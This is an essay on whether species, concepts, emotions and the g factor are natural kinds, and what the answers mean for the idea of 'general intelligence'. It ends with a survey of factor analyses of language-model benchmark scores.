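Other philosophers think there are reasons besides habit to keep the general concept. Brigandt (2003), in *Species pluralism does not imply species eliminativism*, accepts that there are several species concepts but denies that biologists should therefore abandon the general one. Odenbaugh worries that if there is no species category, the Endangered Species Act requires officials to conserve something that doesn't exist, and politicians who want to weaken the Act could exploit the point. He would define species as the smallest lineages that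 a sound classification recognises, whether it sorts by breeding, ancestry or niche. However, the Act also covers subspecies and distinct populations, so animals no longer classed as a species would not necessarily lose their protection.

The biologist Brent Mishler would drop the species rank and judge case by case which lineages deserve protection. Odenbaugh answers that officials need a rule. The Act already lists more than 1,600 species, and without ranks officials would have to consider many thousands more lineages.

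### Whether care is enough

Ereshefsky later advised researchers to say which species concept they are using whenever it affects how readers will understand a study. Someone counting the species in a forest should say whether they are counting interbreeding groups or branches of a family tree, but someone writing about a predator species and its prey doesn't need to specify.

Taylor and Vickers, in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, reply that "being careful" does not work. Care is most likely to fail when two meanings are close, because people don't notice the difference. They also think Ereshefsky overlooked an option between banning the word and carrying on much as before. Selective elimination, their policy, would keep "species" in field guides and remove it from the debates where it misleads people.

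The biodiversity literature supports them. *Mystery of Mysteries* itself reports that some studies count interbreeding groups and others count phylogenetic groups, and that people have compared the totals as if they measured the same thing. The ambiguity misled even people who work with species professionally.

Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ereshefsky would have a biologist write "148 species, using a phylogenetic concept", and Taylor and Vickers would prefer "148 phylospecies". A reader of the original study learns the same thing from either. But someone who copies the number into a table or a news report is likely to keep the prefix and drop the explanation. This gives the new words a modest advantage, but only if biologists will use them. The botanist Verne Grant suggested "biospecies" and "ecospecies" in 1981, and most biologists still write "species".

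### Why "acid" caused less trouble

Chemists have several definitions of "acid" and hardly argue about them. In the 1880s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius defined an acid as a substance that releases hydrogen ions in water, as hydrogen chloride does when it dissolves to make hydrochloric acid. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry separately proposed that an acid is anything that gives a proton (a hydrogen ion) to another substance. This definition doesn't require water. For example, when hydrogen chloride gas meets ammonia gas, it gives the ammonia a proton and the two form a white smoke of ammonium chloride.

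The American chemist Gilbert Lewis proposed a still wider definition in the same year. A Lewis acid accepts a pair of electrons from another substance. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it has no proton to give, but its boron atom has room for two more electrons and can take them from ammonia. It is an acid only on Lewis's definition. The older acids still qualify in a sense, because the proton they give away accepts a pair of electrons.

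Taylor and Vickers report that chemists now universally accept that there are several concepts of acid and that none is the best. Chemists write "Lewis acid" when they mean the widest one, so readers know which concept to apply.

Chemists are calm about this partly because they agree on what each definition is for. They need Lewis's definition to study how boron trifluoride speeds up a reaction, but not to measure the acidity of a solution in water. Chemists doing one kind of work don't think those doing the other have misunderstood what an acid is. Biologists, by contrast, have used rival concepts for the same task, counting species, and have often believed that their own concept was the true one.

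The acid definitions also fit inside one another. A chemist who moves from Arrhenius to Lewis adds new acids but keeps the old ones, so most of what they knew still holds. Species concepts overlap without fitting inside one another. In the example of A, B and C, a biologist who switches from the interbreeding concept to the ecological one has to group B with C instead of A.

Law and policy explain less of the difference than one might expect, since most conservation laws also protect subspecies. But governments, journalists and the compilers of the Red List all want to know how many species there are, which requires a single way of counting them. Nobody needs a count of acids, and a safety inspector can treat boron trifluoride as a toxic and corrosive gas without deciding whether it is an acid.

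General intelligence looks more like species on both points. People want a single answer about whether a given model has it, and a law or contract that depended on the word "AGI" would need one. The definitions can also rank the same systems differently. A system trained on an enormous range of material might do well at thousands of tasks but be slow to learn a new one, while another might learn quickly but know very little. The first is more intelligent if the measure is breadth, and the second if the measure is how efficiently a system acquires skills.

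## Concepts and emotions: psychological categories that some wanted to drop

Psychologists use the word "concept" for the knowledge that lets someone recognise a dog, understand the word "dog" and guess how an unfamiliar dog will behave. Since the 1970s they have developed several rival theories of what this knowledge consists of. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that three of these theories describe real things that have little in common, so psychologists should stop using the word "concept". Another philosopher, Paul Griffiths, made a similar argument about "emotion" in 1997. Both accept that people classify dogs and get angry, but they doubt that all concepts, or all emotions, are similar enough for one theory to explain them. Chemists, by contrast, dropped phlogiston because there was no such substance.

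### Prototypes, examples and theories

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery defines a concept of dogs as the knowledge about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default when classifying, reasoning or understanding speech. "By default" means the knowledge comes to mind whatever the context. For example, most people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man without considering newborn cheetahs or old ones with arthritis.

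One theory is that this knowledge is a prototype, a statistical summary of what dogs are typically like. Another is that it is a set of exemplars, or memories of particular dogs. A third is that it is a small theory made up of beliefs about causes and functions.

The classic evidence for prototypes comes from a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele. They took a few patterns of nine dots and made distorted copies by moving the dots. Participants learnt to sort the copies into groups, one for each original, without seeing the originals. They later sorted the originals about as well as the copies they had studied, and better than new copies. This suggests that they had worked out what the copies in each group had in common.

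However, someone who remembered only the individual copies might do equally well, because the original resembles all of them. Zaki and Cruz, in a commentary on Machery's work, discuss a later version in which participants study heavily distorted copies of one pattern and then judge new patterns. Participants accept the original most often, followed by slightly distorted copies, heavily distorted copies and random patterns. Prototype and exemplar models both predict this order, so the result is weak evidence that people use prototypes rather than exemplars.

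In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer ran an experiment that better distinguished the two theories. They taught people to sort items into two groups. The items differed in four features, such as size and colour, each with two possible values. If the values are written as 1 and 0, group A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and group B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most typical member of group A would be 1111. Anyone sorting by similarity to that prototype should find 1110, which matches it in three features, easier than 1010, which matches it in two. But participants made fewer mistakes with 1010.

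Remembered examples explain why, because 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 differs by one feature from only one other member of A and from two members of B. In Medin and Schaffer's model, each mismatch multiplies the similarity between two items by a number below 1. If it is 0.2, the total similarity of 1110 is 1.32 to group A and 0.41 to group B, so the model puts it in A 76% of the time. For 1010, the totals are 1.42 and 0.13, which gives 92%.

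The evidence for theories includes a 1989 experiment by Lance Rips, who asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between a quarter (a US coin about an inch across) and a pizza. Most said it was more likely to be a pizza, but people asked about resemblance said it was more like the quarter. Those who chose the pizza seem to have known that a mint makes every quarter the same size, while a cook can make a pizza of any size. Comparing the object with typical or remembered coins and pizzas would not explain why the two answers differed.

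The philosopher Thomas Blanchard objects that Rips gave his participants plenty of time. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman could not reproduce the result when they told people to answer quickly. The theory about coins may therefore be background knowledge that people use only when they stop to think, in which case it isn't part of a concept as Machery defines one. Machery replies that speed is evidence that people use some knowledge by default, but that default knowledge doesn't have to come to mind quickly. This is correct under his definition, but it doesn't show that the theory comes to mind in every context.

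He also cites landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers, who often relied on causal mechanisms when they judged whether what was true of some trees would be true of others, and medical students, who learn causal theories of disease before they have any cases to remember. People plausibly have all three sorts of knowledge, even if the famous experiments leave some doubt about how each one works.

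### Machery's case for dropping "concept"

The three sorts of knowledge might be parts of one concept, so finding all of them would not by itself be a reason to drop the word "concept". Machery argues that they are separate, partly because they can produce conflicting judgements that a person accepts as equally good. He and Selja Seppälä gave people pairs of statements such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20% and 80% of participants agreed with both. Machery thinks people use a theory of tomatoes for one statement and a prototype for the other. But the phrase "in a sense" encourages people to look for a reading that makes each statement true, and he admits he has no clear evidence of what they would say without it.

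Machery then argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories have little in common. They contain different information, and people probably acquire them in different ways. People judge how closely a new thing resembles a prototype or an exemplar, using a different calculation for each, but they use theories for something more like causal reasoning. All three are bodies of knowledge in long-term memory, but that is part of the definition of a concept, not something psychologists discovered. A natural kind should support many discoveries that hold across its members, and Machery thinks concepts support few.

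David Danks, who works on formal models of the mind, objects that a single mathematical framework can represent all three, using networks that show how features depend on one another. Machery answers that differential equations describe predators and their prey, nerve impulses and the demand for money, yet nobody concludes that these are one kind of process. This is a good answer because a sufficiently flexible framework can fit things that have nothing else in common.

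In the last step of his argument, Machery presumes that scientists should drop a term that doesn't name a natural kind, unless keeping it clearly does more good than harm. He thinks the term "concept" encourages psychologists to look for one theory that covers all concepts, so they treat evidence for exemplars as evidence against prototypes and neglect what happens when the two lead to different judgments.

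### Griffiths on emotion

In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths describes two main categories of emotion, affect programs and complex emotions. Affect programs are fast, automatic and brief, and they depend on old parts of the brain that people share with many other vertebrates. An example is the anger of a man who feels a sharp poke in the back while queuing outside a nightclub. He spins round with a threatening expression, and his body gets ready to fight. An example of a complex emotion is the guilt of a woman negotiating with her husband and their lawyers as their marriage ends. Her guilt lasts through a long meeting and helps her decide which demands to accept.

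He also suggests, more tentatively, that some emotional behaviour follows a cultural script. Someone who loses a job and goes on a killing spree may be out of control and still be copying real and fictional incidents.

Griffiths concludes that psychologists need separate theories for these states. He compares "emotion" to "vitamin", which covers a varied group of chemicals that people need but can't make for themselves, or can make only in good conditions. "Vitamin" has a clear definition, and some individual vitamins are natural kinds. But investigating the nature of vitamins in general would make little sense, because they do different jobs in the body.

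Griffiths's argument depends on a distinction from biology. Traits are homologous if they descend from the same ancestral trait, and analogous if they evolved separately to do the same job. Bat wings and bird wings are analogous, with similar aerodynamics but very different internal structures. Fear in people and fear in rats are homologous, so neuroscientists can learn about one by studying the other. Fear in rats and fear in octopuses are only analogous, so their mechanisms probably differ more the closer one looks. Griffiths thinks that some quick emotions are only analogous to the complex emotions with the same name. Quick fear and complex fear are both responses to danger, for example, but a psychologist who studies one may learn little about how the other works.

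Language models don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. They learn from text that people wrote, so some of their resemblance to people is a kind of inheritance, but they don't inherit the brains that produced the text.

### Whether a mixed category can still be useful

Daniel Weiskopf accepts that there are several types of concept but denies that psychologists should drop the word. Weiskopf's *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* argues that concepts are a functional kind, as predators are. Creatures with concepts can think about things that are not in front of them, bring together information from different areas and combine ideas without limit. Behaviourists tried and failed to explain human behaviour without anything like concepts, so Weiskopf considers the need for them a discovery rather than a matter of definition.

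He adds that vision may use prototypes too. A prototype that only helps someone see shapes can't combine freely with other thoughts the way one belonging to a concept can. A psychologist who spoke only of "prototypes" couldn't state this difference.

Machery agrees that concepts are a functional kind but replies that not all functional kinds are useful to science. He expects researchers who compare species to learn more by asking which animals have prototypes, or theories, than by asking which have concepts. He also thinks free combination is an arbitrary test, because an animal might combine most but not all of its ideas and still use them much as people do.

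Griffiths reports that Jesse Prinz suggests a different way to unify emotions. Prinz compares basic emotions to shots of hard liquor, and complex emotions to cocktails that mix liquor with other ingredients. If this is right, psychologists could generalise about the effects of basic emotions across emotions that otherwise differ. Griffiths finds the approach promising, but he points out that the quick responses of basic emotions can occur alone and even contradict what a person believes, as they do in phobias. He also leaves open whether some complex emotions contain no basic emotion at all.

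Another critic, Charland, argues that emotion as a whole is a natural kind, because all emotions are felt states that evaluate something. Griffiths replies that felt states are a much larger class, which includes hunger, thirst and pain, so scientists would soon have to divide it up again.

Both sides of these disputes rely on Boyd's property-cluster account of natural kinds. Henry Taylor (2018), who also wrote with Vickers on fragmented concepts, argues in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* that this account can't settle the disputes. Boyd requires the members of a kind to share many properties, but he doesn't specify how many, or in how much detail the properties must match. He also doesn't specify when two similar processes count as one mechanism.

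Weiskopf points out that all concepts can combine, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon". Machery answers that prototypes, exemplars and theories play different roles when concepts combine. Both can be right about the facts. Concepts are a natural kind on a generous reading of Boyd's account but not on a strict one.

Taylor suggests looking instead at whether the general category helps psychologists predict and explain things. For emotion, he uses research on lambs as his case study. The idea that all emotions evaluate events gave researchers a reason to expect emotional behaviour in lambs, but they tested narrower predictions. They predicted that a lamb would startle and its heart would speed up when it detected something sudden, and that it would turn to look and its heart rate would vary when it detected something new.

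He finds the same pattern in research on combined concepts. Psychologists have a background assumption that all concepts can combine, but they can't use it to work out what a particular combination will mean. People might take a "cactus fish" to be a prickly fish because prickliness is part of their prototype of a cactus. They think of a "pet bird" as small and caged because they remember pet birds they have seen.

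Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts or emotions are natural kinds, because the general categories are somewhat useful, but not clearly useful enough to qualify. If so, neither Machery and Griffiths, who want to drop the words, nor their opponents, who want to keep them, can justify their position by claiming to know whether the words name natural kinds.

Similarly, "general intelligence" might support the prediction that next year's model will be better at most things, but not that it will be able to run a persuasion campaign unaided.

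The remaining question is whether the word "concept" does more good than harm, which Machery himself says must decide whether to keep it. He is content to keep "representation", for instance, although it probably doesn't name a natural kind either, because psychologists don't try to build a theory of representations in general. He thinks the word "concept" does encourage them to look for a general theory of concepts, but concedes that his claim that it holds back research is partly speculative.

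In *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, the psychologist James Hampton argues that dropping the notion of a concept would hinder research, because prototypes, exemplars and theories are closely integrated in the mind and researchers need the notion to study how they fit together. Machery thinks researchers can ask how the three work together without using the word "concept". When psychologists need to refer to all of them, he suggests "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition". But that is close to his own definition of a concept, so he would be removing the word and keeping the category. The longer phrase might still discourage people from assuming that everything it covers works in the same way.

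### What psychologists did

Psychologists still use the words "concept" and "emotion", and Griffiths later published in the journal *Emotion Review*. Most of those who replied to Machery rejected his proposal, including many who accepted that there are several types of concept. Machery uses "concept" throughout the article that recommends dropping it, and he cites this as a sign that doing without the word would be cumbersome.

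In reply to Griffiths, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio preferred to "retain the traditional nomenclature" for the time being, to make communication easier. But he divided emotions into background, primary and secondary ones, a split much like the one Griffiths wanted. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino also favours reform over removal, and argues in *How to Define Emotions Scientifically* that researchers can keep using separate categories such as anger and fear only if they transform them. Some psychologists doubt that even these narrower categories are natural kinds. Barrett, in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, reviews evidence against the assumption that anger, sadness and fear each have their own brain mechanism and their own recognisable signs.

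In *Method Before Ontology*, Tümkaya (2026) interprets Machery's and Griffiths's proposals as advice about when scientists should revise or retire a term, rather than as claims about what exists. In *A Defence of the Theoretical Relevance of the Term 'Concept'*, Pino Rojas (2016) argues that a young science should be allowed some imprecise terms if they help research. That is reasonable advice for naming a field of study, but an imprecise term is riskier when someone uses it to predict what an untested system will do.

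Lavoisier's chemists could give up phlogiston because oxygen explained most of what phlogiston had explained. Machery and Griffiths offered narrower terms, which psychologists could adopt while still using "concept" and "emotion". People who want to abolish "general intelligence" are likely to meet the same response, especially as laboratories and investors also use the term. They may have more success with the selective elimination that Taylor and Vickers recommend. If "general intelligence" does survive, that will be poor evidence that it names a natural kind, since "emotion" and "concept" have survived without any agreement that they name natural kinds.

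## The g factor: a strong statistical pattern without an agreed cause

Psychologists have better evidence for a general category of intelligence than for a general category of concepts or emotions. People who do better than most on one mental test tend to do better than most on others, even when the tests are as different as defining words and finding the next shape in a pattern. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold, and the g factor is the statistic that summarises it. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a wide consensus that mental abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. But psychologists don't agree on what causes the pattern, and the cause affects how far it extends to new abilities or new kinds of mind.

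### Spearman's discovery

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested how well people could tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. He also found that pupils' marks in different subjects were all correlated (Shalizi 2016, *Factor Models*). Spearman proposed that each mark depended on a general factor, g, and on something specific to the subject.

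A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. A test's "loading" is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing that connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a pattern test 0.6. Then vocabulary and arithmetic will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and patterns at 0.48, and arithmetic and patterns at 0.42.

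Psychologists observe only the correlations, so they work backwards to the loadings. For vocabulary, they can multiply its correlations with the other two tests and divide by the correlation between those two, which gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. The square root of this is the loading, 0.8. With more tests, they use a computer to find the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with g. In this example the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of about 50%.

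Three tests can't show whether Spearman's model is right, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If a memory test has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying one pair's correlation by the other's should give the same result each time. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

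Spearman found that the school marks he studied came close to meeting this condition, except when he included music. He concluded that a single general factor must exist. Shalizi calls this a logical fallacy, because other models predict the same equalities. Later studies with more tests found departures from the equalities that were too large to be due to chance. Psychologists responded by adding factors for groups of similar tests, which produced a hierarchy of factors.

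### Thomson's alternative

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that tests could be correlated without a general factor, according to Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. He supposed that the mind has very many small abilities, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random selection of them. In his model the bonds are independent, so someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Two tests are correlated only because they use some of the same bonds.

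Suppose there are 1,000 equally important bonds, and a test score is the sum of the bonds the test uses. The vocabulary test uses 640 of them, the arithmetic test 490 and the pattern test 360. Because each test draws its bonds at random, the arithmetic test should use, on average, 49% of the 640 vocabulary bonds, or 313.6. Dividing this overlap by the square root of 640 × 490, which is 560, gives a correlation of 0.56, exactly as in Spearman's model. The other two pairs match as well.

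| Pair of tests | Spearman: product of loadings | Thomson: shared bonds | Thomson: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 313.6 | 313.6 ÷ 560 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and patterns | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 230.4 | 230.4 ÷ 480 = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and patterns | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 176.4 | 176.4 ÷ 420 = 0.42 |

In general, if two tests draw on shares *p* and *q* of the bonds, their expected correlation is √(*pq*). Each share is the square of the test's loading in Spearman's model, so a share of 0.64 corresponds to a loading of 0.8.

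Thomson tried this by using a deck of cards to choose the bonds for each test and rolling dice 5,220 times. Shalizi repeated the exercise on a computer with 50 simulated people, 11 tests and 500 bonds. A single factor accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, and a standard statistical test did not reject Spearman's model, although the simulation contained no general factor. After 200 such simulations, Shalizi concluded that the statistical test has little or no power to tell the two models apart. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) likewise calls them "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

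Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only restated Spearman's theory. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and the number of bonds a test uses is its g loading in another form. Tredoux also complains that Thomson never explained how the mind would divide a problem among hundreds of bonds and then combine the results.

Tredoux is right about the algebra. In the example, a person's total across all 1,000 bonds would correlate at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the three tests, just as g does. But this total doesn't cause anything. If a training course strengthened ten bonds, scores would rise only on the tests that used them, whereas anything that raised a single underlying cause would raise every score. The two models therefore predict different results when someone improves a mind, even though they predict the same correlations.

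Thomson doubted g but did not oppose testing. *An intelligent Scotland* reports that his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in a single year.

### A single cause, mutual help or overlapping processes

Psychologists who think g has a single cause have proposed several candidates. Spearman suggested "mental energy". Arthur Jensen thought that g reflected the frequency of brainwaves, but Curry (2021), in *g as bridge model*, reports that brain imaging has not supported this. Rex Jung and Richard Haier linked performance on IQ tests to a network in the parietal and frontal regions of the brain. Curry considers this a good account of which brain regions are involved, but notes that Jung and Haier don't explain what makes the network more efficient in some people than in others.

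Curry thinks the most promising candidate is working memory, which people use to keep a phone number in mind while they look for paper. Its capacity correlates at 0.6 to 0.8 with "fluid" intelligence, the part of g that reflects reasoning about unfamiliar problems. But its correlation with g as a whole, which also reflects acquired knowledge, is only 0.3 to 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variation in g unexplained.

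In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate but help one another develop. For example, a child who reasons well finds it easier to put thoughts into words, and doing so improves the child's reasoning. A better short-term memory helps a child learn new strategies, which then help the child use memory better.

A simplified version shows how this produces a correlation. Suppose that people's starting levels in reasoning and language are uncorrelated and vary equally. Each ability ends up at its starting level plus 30% of the other's final level. The final levels will then have a correlation of 0.55. With a fraction *m* in place of 30%, the correlation is 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). There is no general ability at the start, and the correlation comes entirely from each ability raising the other.

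Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's. Like Thomson, they think each test uses many mental processes, but they deny that these are a random selection. Almost every test requires some general processes, such as controlling attention, while only some tests require spatial or verbal ones. A weakness in a general process can therefore limit performance on many tests. For example, someone with a huge vocabulary may fail a verbal analogy because they can't keep both halves in mind. In a passage that Curry quotes, Conway and Kovacs conclude that g is "not a thing" but a summary statistic.

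These theories differ on whether abilities would be correlated in a mind unlike ours. If mutualism is right, they would be correlated only if learning one made it easier to learn the others. If process overlap is right, the correlation would depend on whether the mind had bottlenecks that affected most tasks, as attention does in humans.

### Reasons to take g seriously

Serpico (2018) says in *What kind of kind is intelligence?* that the g factor accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores, and some sets of tests give higher figures. But this is weak evidence for a common cause. Shalizi cites a study in which Robert Peterson simulated data that did not come from a factor model and found that a few factors could still easily account for 40% or 50% of the variation.

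A more impressive finding is that different sets of tests give nearly the same g. In 2004, Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported results from 436 adults who had taken three sets of tests, each based on different ideas about what to measure. The g factors from the three sets correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, so psychologists aren't just creating a new g with each choice of tests. However, Thomson's model can explain this result too, because any large and varied set of tests would sample most of the bonds and so give a good estimate of a person's total.

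The g factor also predicts things that the tests don't measure. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) reports that it predicts job performance better than any other psychological measure, with the possible exception of conscientiousness. It predicts education, income and how well people manage everyday tasks such as banking and reading transport timetables. This partly meets the demand for construct validity, since a high score supports conclusions about more than the test itself.

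Still, a strong correlation across a population can be a poor guide to one person's scores. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores higher than 84% of people on the vocabulary test in the example has about a one in four chance of being below average at arithmetic.

Some useful abilities don't follow this pattern. Curry describes a study by Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya, where more than 95% of children had illnesses caused by parasites. Many treated themselves and others with herbal medicines. The children's knowledge of these medicines was unrelated to their fluid intelligence scores and negatively correlated with their English vocabulary. Many families there valued practical skills more than school, and children who spent time on one probably had less time for the other. Learning one ability can therefore hinder another as well as help it, and IQ tests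 mostly measure abilities that schools teach together.

People often cite genetic research as evidence for g, too. Serpico reports that heritability estimates for IQ generally fall between 50% and 80%. Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how far genes determine a trait in an individual. For example, genes give people two arms, but if everyone with one arm had lost the other in a war, the heritability of the number of arms would be zero. High heritability also doesn't show that g has a single cause, since thousands of genes could each affect different abilities.

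Other animals show a similar pattern. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way around and learning to avoid something unpleasant. Mice that learnt one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Since mice have no schooling, schooling can't be the only reason that abilities correlate. But the mice that explored more also tended to learn faster, so part of the factor may reflect temperament. The reasons some mice learn faster than others also may not be the reasons humans can do things that chimpanzees can't.

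### Serpico's case against a kind

Serpico asks whether general intelligence is a natural kind and begins by pointing out that it doesn't look like one. Natural kinds are usually categories of things, such as gold or tigers, but geneticists treat general intelligence as a property that everyone has to some degree, like height.

The g factor does no better as an essence. Two people with the same low IQ score may have different strengths and weaknesses, and one may have had a head injury while the other grew up malnourished. Most low scores have no single underlying cause, and neither do most high ones. Some conditions are exceptions. People with phenylketonuria carry a genetic variant that prevents them from processing a common component of food, which damages the developing brain unless they follow a special diet.

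Serpico then considers Boyd's property-cluster account. On this account, g would be the mechanism that holds together a cluster of properties: people's abilities on different tests, the mental processes behind those abilities and their biological correlates. But nobody has shown that g is a mechanism. If it is only a statistic, it can't hold the properties together, and Serpico concludes that they would then be a mere set, with no grounds for calling them a natural kind.

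This conclusion is too quick because, as Serpico notes, Boyd allows the mechanism to consist of several processes. If van der Maas is right, abilities are correlated because they help one another develop, which is the sort of process Boyd had in mind. General intelligence could then be a property cluster even if g doesn't cause it. On Slater's account, it would need only reliable links between abilities, not a mechanism, though the one in four chance in the arithmetic example suggests that the links are fairly weak.

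Serpico's advice to researchers is more persuasive. He compares searching for genes for general intelligence to searching for genes for how fast an animal can escape predators. Biologists can measure differences in speed, but they will learn more by studying the separate traits that contribute to it. He thinks geneticists should likewise study particular mental processes, and he concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind in any sense.

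### Curry's case for keeping g

Curry agrees that no part of a person's mind is g, but thinks the statistic is still useful in explanations. Curry calls it a "bridge model", meaning a simplified description of how intelligence in the everyday sense relates to the mechanisms in the mind that make it possible. Curry takes everyday intelligence to be skill, compared with other people, at solving problems that somebody thinks worth solving. The statistic describes everyday intelligence poorly because it leaves out much of what people in different cultures count as smart, and it describes the mechanisms poorly because it leaves out how they work. But it does capture the part of everyday intelligence that a network of interacting mechanisms produces.

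A car's acceleration figure is similar. It measures the combined effect of the engine, tyres and weight, which drivers care about, but it doesn't describe any of them individually. It also leaves out much of what drivers like about a fast car.

Curry uses this idea to explain why g predicts success so well. Employers pay people for solving problems rather than for having a large working memory, so a measure of what the mechanisms achieve together should predict pay better than a measure of any one of them.

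In *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*, Curry (2025) describes IQ as a real mental kind because psychologists have used it successfully to study differences between people. Serpico and Curry largely agree about how the mind works, but disagree about whether a real kind must help explain how it works or only has to be useful in some successful line of research. IQ is useful in research but probably doesn't explain how the mind works, so I think it makes sense to keep using g to compare people, but not as the name of a mechanism.

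### Differences between people and abilities within one

Both sides of this debate discuss differences between people. An IQ score shows how far someone is above or below the average for their age, and g summarises how such differences correlate across tests. Neither measures how much a person can do in absolute terms. Average performance on IQ tests rose substantially during the twentieth century, but the average IQ stayed at 100 because test makers kept resetting the scale.

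AGI, on the other hand, requires an ability that a single system can have even with nothing to compare it to. A population of identical clones would have no g factor, because they would all score the same, but every clone could be brilliant at everything. Conversely, if a hundred pocket calculators had processors of different speeds, the ones that add fastest would also divide and find square roots fastest. A single factor would account for nearly all the differences in speed, even though none of the calculators could read a sentence. The presence or absence of a strong g factor therefore doesn't show whether the members of a population have broad abilities.

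*Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) draws a related distinction between psychometric g, the statistical pattern in a population, and neurocognitive g, the supposed general mechanism inside each person's brain. Serpico and Frixione consider psychometric g well established and neurocognitive g doubtful.

Serpico and Frixione think that whether g can guide AI research depends on the researchers' goal. Researchers who try to simulate human intelligence by copying the mechanisms behind it would need neurocognitive g, and Serpico and Frixione advise them not to rely on it. For example, the AI researcher Pei Wang has suggested giving a machine one general-purpose mechanism that coordinates its specialised programs. Serpico and Frixione doubt that this is a good strategy, and expect general intelligence to emerge from many interacting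 processes instead.

Other researchers only want a machine that behaves as intelligently as a person, however it works inside. Serpico and Frixione think psychometric g could help these researchers, because IQ tests could be one way to assess the machine's behaviour.

However, an IQ test is informative about a person because its results correlate with other abilities in people. Many IQ tests ask people to repeat a list of digits backwards, and those who can manage a long list tend to reason well too. A computer can reverse a million digits with one line of code, but nobody would infer from this that it can reason. To treat a machine's IQ score as evidence of its other abilities, we need to know whether the same abilities correlate in machines. Researchers have begun to investigate this by running factor analyses on AI models' benchmark scores.

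## Whether AI systems' abilities rise and fall together

A factor analysis of AI systems treats each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) as a test. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and this pattern is usually stronger than it is in people. This seems to support inferring a model's untested abilities from its tested ones. But the same models can do very well at one task and badly at another that people find easier, which seems to undermine that inference.

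### The first factor studies

In 2023 Ryan Burnell, Andrew Conway (one of the psychologists who proposed process overlap theory) and two colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the average correlation between tasks was 0.56 and that the analysis produced three factors, which the researchers called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with a measure of model size. The sample was too small for the three-factor model to fit well by the usual standards.

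In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, left after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. They tried to sort the benchmarks into categories that psychologists use for people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with one general factor did fit, and that factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

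They called the factor "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, explains that they thought it resembled crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people acquire, and found little sign of fluid intelligence. If they are right, the factor poorly predicts how a model will perform on tasks unlike anything in its training.

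### One large factor in later samples

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, which is the variation in scores that the tests share. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

He then added model size to the analysis and allowed for the S-shaped curve that scores follow, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. Instead of one dominant factor, he found three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he allowed for the curve and left size out. So the change seems to have come from allowing for the curve, not from including size. This weakens his case that the dominant factor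 reflected only model size, though it also shows that the number of large factors can depend on a technical assumption.

His three factors suggest that abilities can all grow with model size but start to improve at different sizes. The first factor, which covers simple counting and reading formulas, rises even in fairly small models. The second, which covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, starts to rise in larger models. The third, which covers tasks with many steps to keep track of, appears mostly in the largest models.

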